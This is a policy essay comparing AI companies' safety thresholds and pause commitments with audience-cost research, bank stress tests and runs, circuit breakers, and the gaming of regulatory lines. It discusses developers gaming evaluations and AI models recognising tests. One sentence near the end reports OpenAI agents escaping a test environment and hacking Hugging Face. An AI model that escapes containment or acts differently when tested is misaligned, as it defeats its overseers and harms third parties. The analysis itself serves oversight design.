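The students kept their pledges when doing so was in their individual interest. A company that promises to stop at a red line may have to keep its promise when stopping isn't in its interest, and the hope is that public embarrassment would then make it do so. Political scientists call the penalty for backing down from a public promise an audience cost, and have measured it mainly in surveys about foreign policy.

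In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz described to more than a thousand American adults an imaginary crisis in which one country invaded another and the United States did nothing to stop it. Some read that the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders back and then didn't. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. That is enough to worry a politician, but the empty threat didn't change most people's verdict.

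Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) that some people disapprove of the president for making a military threat in the first place, so part of Tomz's 16 points may not be a penalty for inconsistency. A company's promise to hold back wouldn't provoke that disapproval, and its audience cost could therefore be smaller.

A promise to hold back is more like a promise to stay out of a war than a threat to enter one. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), by Jack Levy and colleagues, compared presidents who abandoned a threat with presidents who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Both lost support, but those who joined the conflict lost less, partly because people were more willing to accept that new information had justified the change. This is discouraging for red lines, because an AI company that resumes development after promising to stop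 would be in the position of the president who joined the conflict.

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that a president who abandoned a threat could greatly reduce the penalty by explaining that new information had made the threat unwise. AI companies will nearly always have such an explanation, and sometimes a true one, because their tests and models change every few months. A company could make the excuse harder to abuse by publishing in advance what evidence would justify changing its promise, and by letting an outside reviewer decide whether that evidence exists.

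Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubt that audience costs have much effect outside surveys. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they examined international crises and found that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to commit themselves. The vague commitments in AI companies' safety frameworks are similar. They also argue that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Customers may likewise forgive a company for releasing a useful model early if nothing goes wrong.

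The surveys measure what people say about a president in an imaginary crisis. A company answers to customers, investors and employees. They can punish it by leaving if it breaks a promise, but they may also gain from the breach. Its researchers might be the most important audience because they understand the promise and are hard to replace.

### From students to AI companies

Experiments with students are most useful for showing how people think about one another. Like the students, managers probably stop after a step or two of reasoning about what others believe, and they may also put too much trust in evidence only they have seen. But a large company can hire people to work through a rival's likely response. If this brings its behaviour closer to the theory, it will react more strongly to public news than the students did. Heinemann and colleagues invited some students back for a second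 session. These students started attacking at slightly lower values of Y, but there were too few to tell whether experience was the cause.

The number of players also matters. Heinemann and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which pairs reached the best joint outcome even in difficult conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after practising in easier games. In their own experiment, no group settled on a plan that needed more than 12 of its 15 members. A handful of AI developers might find it easier to coordinate than a large group of students, but losing any one of them would also do more damage to the joint effort. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, two groups failed even though they knew where the threshold was, in each case because one student contributed much less than promised.

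The stakes were also small. The students in Frankfurt earned about €17 to €22 for up to two hours' work, and those in New York about $30. Someone who trusts a partner with a few euros might not do so when a company is at stake. On the other hand, companies deal with each other for years and can retaliate, whereas most students never learned who had let them down.

The biggest difference between these experiments and AI development is that the experimenters chose the payoffs. Students knew how much they would lose in a disaster, how much they would gain by attacking, and that everyone else faced the same payoffs. AI developers disagree about all of these, and a company may not know whether its rivals see the race as a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Experiments can show how people behave in one of these games, but not which game the companies are playing.

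## What happened when banks and markets published triggers and test results

A bank can't repay all its depositors at once because it promises repayment on demand but lends most of their money out for years. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that this can make a run self-fulfilling. Depositors can safely leave their money in if they expect others to do the same, but if they expect others to withdraw, they should withdraw quickly too, even if the bank's loans are good. *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (Goldstein and Pauzner, 2005) modeled this as a global game, in which a run happens only if the loans are worse than a certain cut-off. The cut-off is higher when the bank pays more to people who withdraw early. Some of the banks that fail would have survived if everyone had left their money in. News about a bank can therefore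 cause or prevent its failure, and regulators have had to decide what to publish with money at stake.

### Test results in the United States and Europe

By early 2009, investors couldn't tell which large American banks were solvent, so they assumed the worst. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve responded with a stress test, which estimated how much each of the 19 largest banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. They published each bank's results in May. Ten banks had to raise a total of $75 billion, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, worked at the Treasury at the time. Nine of the ten banks found private investors within the six-month deadline. Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the cost of insuring large banks' debt fell to its level before the worst of the crisis.

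The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used* (2019) concludes that experience has shown the opposite of what many analysts had warned, which was that publishing losses bank by bank would cause panic. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had already worked out which banks would have capital gaps, but not how large the gaps would be. Shares fell in banks whose gaps were larger than expected, but the news didn't start a run.

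Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) found in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* that the results of the later annual tests moved share prices and trading volumes, especially for riskier and more indebted banks. They found little evidence that publication led private analysts to produce less information, which was one of Morris and Shin's worries about public signals.

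In 2009, the Treasury promised capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise enough privately. Barr thinks this backstop played a big part in the test's success. Without it, announcing that Bank of America was $33.9 billion short might have made the bank fail. The backstop also makes it hard to tell how much publication achieved by itself, as do the government's guarantees of bank debt at the time and the general recovery in share prices, which began in March, two months before the results.

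European supervisors published much better results, but publishing them did much less good. In July 2010, they tested 91 banks and failed seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In July 2011, the new European Banking Authority tested 90 banks and failed eight, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably, but governments had to rescue it in October. Neither test properly allowed for a default by a European government, which was what investors feared most.

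American supervisors had found problems at more than half of the banks they tested, which made the passes believable. European supervisors also had a reason to find only small capital gaps, because they had no common fund for repairing weak banks and nobody could have promised to fill a large gap. Ireland's central bank did better in March 2011, when it hired an outside firm to examine the banks' loans and announced that four banks needed €24 billion. By then Ireland had international loans to pay for it.

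An AI company that reports after every test that its model is safely below the threshold has the same credibility problem as the bank supervisors of 2010. Its reassurances will be more credible if it has sometimes reported that a model was not safely below the threshold, and it will be more willing to report that if an alarming result leads to a manageable fix.

### The Federal Reserve's change of course

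After 2009, the Federal Reserve repeated the stress test every year. It published the hypothetical recession and each bank's results, but not the full models it used to calculate them. In its 2019 notice, it agreed to release some important equations and the losses its models predicted on hypothetical loan portfolios. It held back the rest because banks could use the details to improve their results without reducing their risks. Banks might also all buy the assets on which the models predicted small losses, or copy the official models and stop looking for risks themselves. Some banks had asked to see more in private, but the Federal Reserve refused to tell them anything it didn't also tell the public.

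Banks had gamed the tests to some extent even without the full models. In the late 2010s, some bought cheap insurance against a deep recession like the one in the test. Barr says this cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, although the insurance would have become far too expensive to renew once a real recession began.

The United States had already tried full publication once. From 2002, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies, used a stress test to set their capital requirements, and the law required it to publish every equation and scenario. Both companies passed in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. In September 2008, the government took them over, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen found that actual mortgage defaults were four to five times as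 high as the test had forecast. The regulator had never updated the model, which relied on data from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997. A regularly updated version with a few extra variables would have revealed the shortage of capital a year earlier.

Frame and colleagues suggest that publication was one reason the model never changed, because every revision would have required a cumbersome public process. They also blame a hypothetical housing slump that was too mild, with prices falling 11% when they actually fell 18%. So the case is better evidence of rigidity, which Anthropic also complained about, than of cheating.

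A lawsuit changed the Federal Reserve's position. Since 2020, test results had directly set part of the capital that each bank must hold, and in December 2024 bank trade groups sued, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the models and scenarios behind such a requirement. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), which the board issued that October, proposed publishing the equations, variables and coefficients of all 21 component models and letting the public comment each year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. The board argued that outside experts would find mistakes, banks could plan their lending better, and investors could judge banks' risks for themselves. It conceded that banks would find it easier to tailor their holdings to the test.

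The proposal also includes two defences against gaming. The test would use each bank's accounts from 30 September instead of 31 December, so that the accounts would be closed before the scenarios came out. The board could also test banks' trading positions on any date in a full year, instead of a date within a five-month window. The drawback of using earlier accounts is that the results would be based on data three months older.

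Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, opposed the package. Barr expects banks to object to every assumption that raises their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that are too lenient, so each round of comments would weaken the test a little. The first changes already pointed in that direction, according to Barr, because the new loss models would have made the banks look about $115 billion better capitalised in the 2024 or 2025 tests, although the board expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this. Barr also objected that publication can't be reversed, since the banks would still have the models even if the comments showed that publishing them was a mistake.

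Barr's alternative was to stop using the test to set capital, raise the ordinary requirements to compensate, and continue publishing each bank's results while keeping the models secret. However, Leitner and Williams show in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023) that banks may avoid useful lending for fear of failing if they don't know how a regulator will judge them, so revealing part of the model can be better than revealing none.

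The board adopted the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. It will also average each bank's results over two years. A Chinese-language report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, adds that the averaging starts in 2028 and that the board expects the package to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements. Large trading banks will face two hypothetical market shocks a year, and the worse of the two results will count.

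It is too early to know whether publication has weakened the test. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the banks' test-based capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called the freeze the stagnation that publication was bound to cause. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in June the banks' capital fell less under the test than in any year since 2020. This is weak evidence that the banks gamed the test, because the results couldn't change their requirements and Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards.

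An AI evaluator could copy the first defence by publishing its questions only after a developer has finished training a model, but it would need new questions for the next model.

### News that started a run

On the evening of Thursday 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a large British mortgage lender, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Queues formed outside its branches the next morning, and customers withdrew about £1 billion that day, roughly 4% of the savings it held. British deposit insurance then covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so people with large savings had good reason to queue. The run ended after the government guaranteed all the bank's existing deposits on Monday evening.

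Hyun Song Shin points out in *Reflections on Northern Rock* (2009) that the savers' queues were the second run on the bank. Professional lenders began refusing to renew their loans to it in August, before most savers knew of any trouble. Withholding a test result from the public doesn't prevent a run by those who already have the information, and in AI the people most likely to have it are rival developers.

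Silicon Valley Bank collapsed much faster. After markets closed on Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Customers, many of them technology companies that knew one another, withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion on Friday. Together that was about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning and on Sunday promised that every depositor would get their money back.

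The bank's accounts had shown for months that its bonds were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid for them, a loss nearly as large as its capital. Anyone could have read this, but few depositors did, and none could assume that the others had. Wednesday's announcement alerted everyone at once. An AI company's test results might likewise draw no reaction on page 150 of a system card, then set off a rush when a press release repeats them.

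In both runs, customers were reacting to the bank's attempt to fix its problems. A troubled bank needs emergency support and new capital, but each bank's request became public before anyone had guaranteed the result, so customers learned about the trouble without any assurance that it was over. In 2009, American banks disclosed far larger capital gaps, but Treasury money was already available to fill them. A developer that announces emergency security measures for an unreleased model is in a position similar to Northern Rock's if its rivals hear of the danger before anyone can tell them what the other developers will do.

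### Why central banks hide some of their loans

Banks will pay extra to avoid stigma, the suspicion that a bank taking emergency loans is weak. Armantier and colleagues (2015), in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, compared the Federal Reserve's ordinary emergency loans with an auction it set up so that many banks would borrow together. Banks were willing to pay about 0.44 percentage points more interest to avoid the emergency loans, and 1.26 points more after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

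In 1932, newspapers printed the names of some American banks that had secretly borrowed from a government rescue agency. Sriya Anbil found in *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2018) that the named banks lost about 5% to 7% more of their deposits than borrowers whose names stayed secret. The Federal Reserve now publishes the names of its emergency borrowers after two years, when depositors no longer have a reason to withdraw their money but historians and Congress can still check what the Fed did.

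Secrecy can also mislead people who need the information. In the autumn of 2008, the Bank of England secretly lent up to £61.6 billion to the banks RBS and HBOS. That November, shareholders of Lloyds, another bank, voted to buy HBOS without knowing about its loan. The Bank of England didn't reveal the lending for another year.

A third option is to make every firm take the remedy. In October 2008, the US Treasury pressed nine large banks to accept $125 billion of public capital together, so that accepting it would not reveal which of them needed it. Stigma is a good reason to let a developer ask a government confidentially for help securing a dangerous model, and for the government to publish an account later. A government could also openly order the same security upgrade at every leading developer without revealing whose model had prompted the order.

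### China's circuit breakers

A stock-market circuit breaker is a rule whose trigger and response are both public. China introduced one at the start of 2016. If an index of 300 large companies fell or rose by 5%, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and at 7% it would stop for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% soon after lunch. About seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%. The index hit both limits again on 7 January, and the whole trading day lasted about half an hour, including the pause. The authorities suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

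Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which prices move towards a known trigger because people hurry to trade before it stops them. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows how this can happen without panic. In its model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. An investor with borrowed money can't risk being stuck with the shares while trading is closed, so the optimists sell as the trigger gets closer. That leaves the pessimists to set a lower price, so the rule makes both a halt and the sharp fall it was meant to contain more likely.

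Evidence from real markets is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho and colleagues, 2003) found that Taiwanese shares accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but found only weak signs of this at the lower one. American circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group that reviewed them found no clear magnet effect. The first two American triggers, at 7% and 13%, are much further apart than China's, which were separated by two percentage points. Chinese investors also had other reasons to sell in January 2016, including weak economic news and a falling currency, and shares kept falling that month without the breakers.

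AI developers could rush in the same way if a rule required them all to pause once any model reached a certain level of hacking ability. A company that expects the pause next month has a reason to finish training or release its model this month, perhaps with less testing, because it will keep whatever lead it has when the pause begins. The rule could weaken this incentive by also covering models completed in the weeks before the trigger, or by adding safeguards in widely spaced steps before a full pause.

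Hiding the trigger would also remove the magnet effect, but students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the danger line was. Traders can race towards a published trigger only because they also see the index every second. A less drastic option than hiding the trigger would be to tell AI developers exactly where the line is, but let them learn how close the leading model has come to it only at intervals, or only from an evaluator.

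### Where AI developers differ from banks

A race among AI developers would probably be slower than a bank run, which gives a regulator more time to step in. A bank's customer can withdraw a deposit by phone within minutes and is then safe, while a developer that decides to race needs months to train a model and still faces whatever danger the race creates. A race would also be harder to spot, because skipped tests and longer training runs are less visible than queues outside a bank. Bad news could do harm within days if it led a developer to release a model it had already trained, which is the fastest move open to it.

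There are also very few leading AI developers, which makes it easier for them to coordinate than it was for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, who couldn't have agreed to wait even if most of them had wanted to. The heads of these companies can talk to one another, within the limits of antitrust law, and a government can call them all to one meeting, as the US Treasury did with the banks. However, a single holdout could still undo whatever they agreed.

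The backstop would be the hardest part of the banking system to reproduce for AI. A central bank can lend a sound bank as much money as its depositors demand, and if they believe this, most of them never withdraw their deposits. But no institution can give a developer back the months it loses by pausing. A government could cover some of the costs of the delay or guarantee the company's contracts, but a developer that stops mainly fears that its rivals won't. The nearest equivalent to a deposit guarantee would be an enforceable rule requiring rivals to stop too, and it would have to be in place before anyone published an alarming test result.

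## How firms and AI developers game a known line

A rule that forces every developer to stop at a certain point also gives each of them a reason to avoid reaching it, at least on paper. A company can keep its product just under the line, choose a favourable test, shape the product to the test so that the result is a poor guide to normal use, or interpret the line so that an unwelcome result doesn't count as crossing it. Firms in other industries have done all four, and hiding the rule would have prevented only some of these tactics.

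### When it pays to hide a test

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares a school test to police patrols on a road too long to watch. Suppose the road is 100 miles long, ten patrols can each watch one mile, and a driver gains $10 from speeding over any mile. If the patrols are hidden, a driver has a 10% chance of meeting one on each mile. With a $150 fine, speeding costs a driver $15 a mile on average, which is more than the gain, so nobody speeds. If the fine is only $80, the average cost falls to $8 a mile and everybody speeds, so the police should announce where they are to make drivers at least slow down on those ten miles.

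Hiding the patrols is therefore better when the fine, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the gain from speeding. A student who finds learning hard is like a driver with a lot to gain from speeding. Lazear concludes that a teacher should tell such students exactly what the test requires, because otherwise they may not study at all.

The police can also combine the two policies by announcing that they will patrol part of the road but hiding their positions within it. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) finds that random periods of unusually close surveillance can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. The table shows the number of miles on which drivers would obey the speed limit under each policy.

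| Fine | Patrols hidden along the whole road | Exact positions announced | Patrolled stretch announced, positions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| $80 | 0 | 10 | 79 |
| $30 | 0 | 10 | 29 |

An evaluator with time to check only ten of a hundred dangerous abilities must similarly choose whether to name them. If a bad result would delay a valuable product by months, a developer that doesn't know which ten should prepare for all hundred. If it would lead only to a critical paragraph in a report, the developer may prepare for none. In that case, the evaluator would achieve more by naming the ten abilities, or by announcing that this year's tests will cover hacking while keeping the individual tasks secret.

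People may also neglect whatever a test rewards least. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who needs two tasks done and a worker who alone knows which is easier. If the employer publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task, or even a menu of rates for the worker to choose from, some workers will do only one task. The employer can do better by preparing two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and committing to choose between them at random after the work is done. A cautious worker will then put effort into both tasks as insurance.

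This has a cost, because cautious workers want extra pay for accepting the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme is always better if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, isn't cautious enough, or works for an employer who doesn't much need a balance between the tasks. Secrecy is better if, for example, the worker finds one task only slightly easier, or is very cautious and the employer can measure performance accurately.

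AI developers meet two of these conditions for secrecy. They know better than any regulator which safeguards are easiest for them, and society needs a balance of safeguards, since an AI model that refuses to help with weapons can still be dangerous if it hacks hospitals. It is less clear that developers are cautious enough. A company whose next round of funding depends on one launch would probably prepare for every test, while a large company with many products might treat a failure as an ordinary business expense. The worker in the model knows both tasks and both formulas, and is unsure only about which formula will apply. A regulator following this model would publish the full list of dangers and hide how much each will count.

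Both theories assume that the person who might game the test doesn't know its contents, but AI developers write most of their own thresholds and run most of their own tests. Hiding a test from the public doesn't stop the company that wrote it from gaming it, so secrecy helps against gaming only if someone else sets the test.

### Staying just under the line

French firms take on several expensive duties when they reach 50 employees, such as running a works council and following a special procedure for large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found more than twice as many manufacturing firms with 49 employees as with 50. They estimated that the rules are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for larger firms and reduce national output by about 3.4%, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These estimates depend on their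 model of the economy, but the drop at 50 employees is visible in the raw data.

*L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés* (Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, 2010) found that firms clustered just below these thresholds much less in payroll records than in the headcounts they gave on their tax returns. Apparently, only some of the firms that reported being below a threshold had stayed that small, and the rest had counted their staff in a way that made them look smaller.

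Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, did something similar openly and legally. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that met a computing-power threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a version of its newer H100 with a similarly slower connection. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

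In October 2023 the US government dropped connection speed from the rule, which now measured total computing power and computing power relative to a chip's size. This brought both new versions for China under the restrictions. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 on the measure of total power, just under a limit of 2,400. The H20 was much weaker than the H100 at training models but had more memory and faster access to it, which helps with running them. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, but it relented that summer.

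In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day." If chipmakers believe such a threat, they have less reason to design a product that only just complies, but the threat also makes the published limit a poor guide to what they may sell.

Staying just under a line isn't always gaming. If a developer leaves dangerous biology out of a model's training data to keep the model below a weapons threshold, the threshold has worked. The A800 was a problem because its slower connection removed little of its usefulness for AI. A safety threshold fails in the same way if a developer can lower the measured quantity while leaving the danger almost unchanged.

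### Choosing the test and shaping the product

Schools can raise their average scores by changing who takes the test. *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2005) examined 41,803 incidents in which schools suspended two students. Schools punished weaker students more harshly than stronger ones throughout the year, but the gap grew substantially around the annual test, and only in the year groups that took it.

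AI companies can test several versions of a model and publish only the score they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, and that Meta privately tested 27 versions there before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good versions got scores with a random error of typically 10 points, the best score would on average be about 20 points above the true level. On a test for dangerous abilities, where developers have a reason to prefer low scores, they could exploit the same luck by reporting the lowest of several results.

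In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Keeping the emissions limit secret would not have prevented this, because the cheating depended on a test procedure that was public and always the same. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

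Carmakers also did much of this legally, because the rules let them prepare test cars in ways that no ordinary driver would. The International Council on Clean Transportation, in *From Laboratory to Road* (2018), compared the official carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars with their emissions in everyday driving. Everyday emissions were about 8% higher than the official figures in 2001 and 39% higher in 2017, though the gap levelled off in the last few years of that period.

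Surprise inspections, an obvious remedy for gaming, don't always find more problems than announced ones. Ehlers and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to inspections with or without notice. Inspectors checked each hospital against 113 indicators of quality and safety. They recorded failures 0.6 percentage points less often in the surprise inspections, a difference that could be due to chance.

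One possible reason is that a hospital can't reorganise its care of patients in the weeks before a visit, so advance notice helps it little. Surprise should matter more when the subject can easily change its behaviour just for the test, as Volkswagen's cars did. AI models are more like the cars than the hospitals, since a developer can change a model's settings in minutes. The equivalent of the road test would be to examine the version customers use, after its release and without warning.

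### Computing power as a line

Some AI laws apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, and models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. The count was never meant to measure danger by itself, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it to pick out models for closer examination. The paper also recommends updating the threshold and adding other measures as the technology changes.

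Until recently, the main worry was that fixed lines would catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European line by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

A fixed line can also miss some of the most capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan attributed this to rapid improvements in training methods. Anthropic clarified that the figure included the later stages of training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong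 (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26.

Outsiders had assumed much higher compute figures. Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations as a burden on small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the proposed limit.

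Anthropic's disclosure shows that the threshold is losing its meaning, but it is not evidence that the company tried to evade the law. Computing power is expensive, so any developer would use less of it if it could get the same model, with or without a legal threshold. A developer trying to escape the rule would probably stop just short of 10^26 operations, as French firms stop at 49 employees, but Anthropic wrote that many of its models had used considerably less. Anthropic also published this information itself, which a company exploiting a loophole would be unlikely to do.

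Keeping the number 10^26 secret would not have helped, because training methods would have improved anyway. Kumar and Manning considered a line that moves with the largest training run so far, such as one covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. They expected such a line to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the line could still miss a dangerous model trained efficiently.

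Lines based on computing power may also become easier to game. Developers can improve a model after its first stage of training, so a limit on one stage encourages them to put more work into another. Kaplan warned of this when discussing a proposed limit on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training.

A rule could instead limit what a company does with its computers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to each purpose. In its example, a company slowing down would cut the share spent on making models more capable from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version couldn't withstand determined cheating, but that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The scheme also has to define capabilities research, since a company could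 otherwise label its capabilities experiments as safety work.

### Deciding that the line has not been crossed

A developer may also get a worrying result from a fair test and still conclude, without cheating, that the model is below the threshold, because the evidence is often ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. When careful people are this unsure, a company that prefers one answer can probably find an employee who honestly believes it.

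The temptation to stay silent grows with the cost of the response. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs a company $20 million in safeguards and delays. If it stays silent and the model is over the line, there is a 50% chance that somebody will prove it, which would cost the company $100 million. A company that cared only about money would declare the threshold crossed if it thought the model was more than 40% likely to be over the line. If safeguards and delays cost $45 million, it would wait until it was more than 90% sure. If they cost more than $50 million, it would stay silent even if it were certain.

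This temptation was part of Anthropic's case for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. An escape clause in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. Williams and Freund point out that keeping the promise to pause while relying on this clause would also have given the company an incentive to argue that a model added little to the overall risk even when it added a lot.

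Companies can resist the temptation to stay silent. Anthropic declared its weapons threshold provisionally crossed in May 2025, although this obliged it to apply costly protections. It acted because it couldn't rule out the danger, a lower standard than proving it. A rule that treats doubt as a crossing leaves a company less room to benefit from ambiguous evidence, but the company can still decide how much doubt is reasonable.

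Anthropic weakened the consequences of crossing a line, so a company loses less by being honest, but less happens when it is. The other solution is to make a crossing more likely to be proven. In the example, a company facing $45 million in costs would declare at 45% instead of 90% if outside reviewers would always discover a crossing. The reviewers would need access to the evidence itself, because the public can't judge an interpretation of results it hasn't seen.

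A line can also exclude something most people would expect it to cover, even when nobody is gaming it. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting. The government interpreted the law in this case, but a company deciding whether to report its own incident could use the same wording to stay silent.

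### A public line with secret questions

One response to gaming is to publish the line but keep the test secret. Students know the syllabus and the pass mark before an examination but can't predict the questions, so their safest plan is to study the whole syllabus. Ederer and colleagues recount that two British health researchers recommended this approach for hospitals in 2004, after hospitals had learned to game published performance targets.

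Having an outside party set the test and keep its questions secret works well against two kinds of gaming by AI developers. A developer can't choose a favourable test or train a model on questions it has never seen. AI models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is another reason to keep test content out of public text.

However, secret test questions help only if they stay secret. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt on teachers who obtained test papers early, taught the exact answers or changed what students had written. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. AI tests could be compromised in a similar way if evaluators run their questions on the developer's computers or depend on its funding. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged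 that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, but outsiders had no way to check.

Tests for dangerous abilities also differ from school examinations because a developer, unlike a student, can gain from a low score. A model may score low because nobody tried hard to draw out its full abilities. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, so the evaluator also needs enough time and access to find out what the model can do at its best.

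Keeping test questions secret also doesn't prevent a company from staying just under the line. If the line is 10^26 operations, a developer can stop at 9 × 10^25 without knowing anything about the test. A company that judges its own results can interpret them generously whether or not it saw the questions beforehand.

A vaguer line would be harder to stay just under, because nobody would know exactly where it was. Ederer and colleagues mention this as a possible reason courts often prefer loose standards to specific rules. But loose wording makes it easier to argue that a model hasn't crossed the line, so it works only if someone other than the company decides. Raimondo's warning to chipmakers was vague, but her department decided which chips to restrict. Most AI companies' safety frameworks set vague thresholds and let the company judge whether a model has crossed them, so developers can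 use whichever interpretation suits them.

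## What happened to the thresholds that AI companies published

A developer that finds its own threshold inconvenient can rewrite it as well as reinterpret it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, with a dated list of changes, so outsiders can see how long its promises lasted. They can't tell from this record whether publicity makes commitments last, because they have no private commitments to compare it with. If another company privately decided in 2023 to stop at some level of danger and dropped the idea a year later, nobody outside would know. Public promises can therefore look less durable than private ones even if they last longer.

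### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards. In announcing it, the company acknowledged that the policy implicitly required a pause in training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

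At first, Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. A footnote in the October 2024 version contained a much wider exception, which covered ordinary competition with a careless rival. If another leading developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

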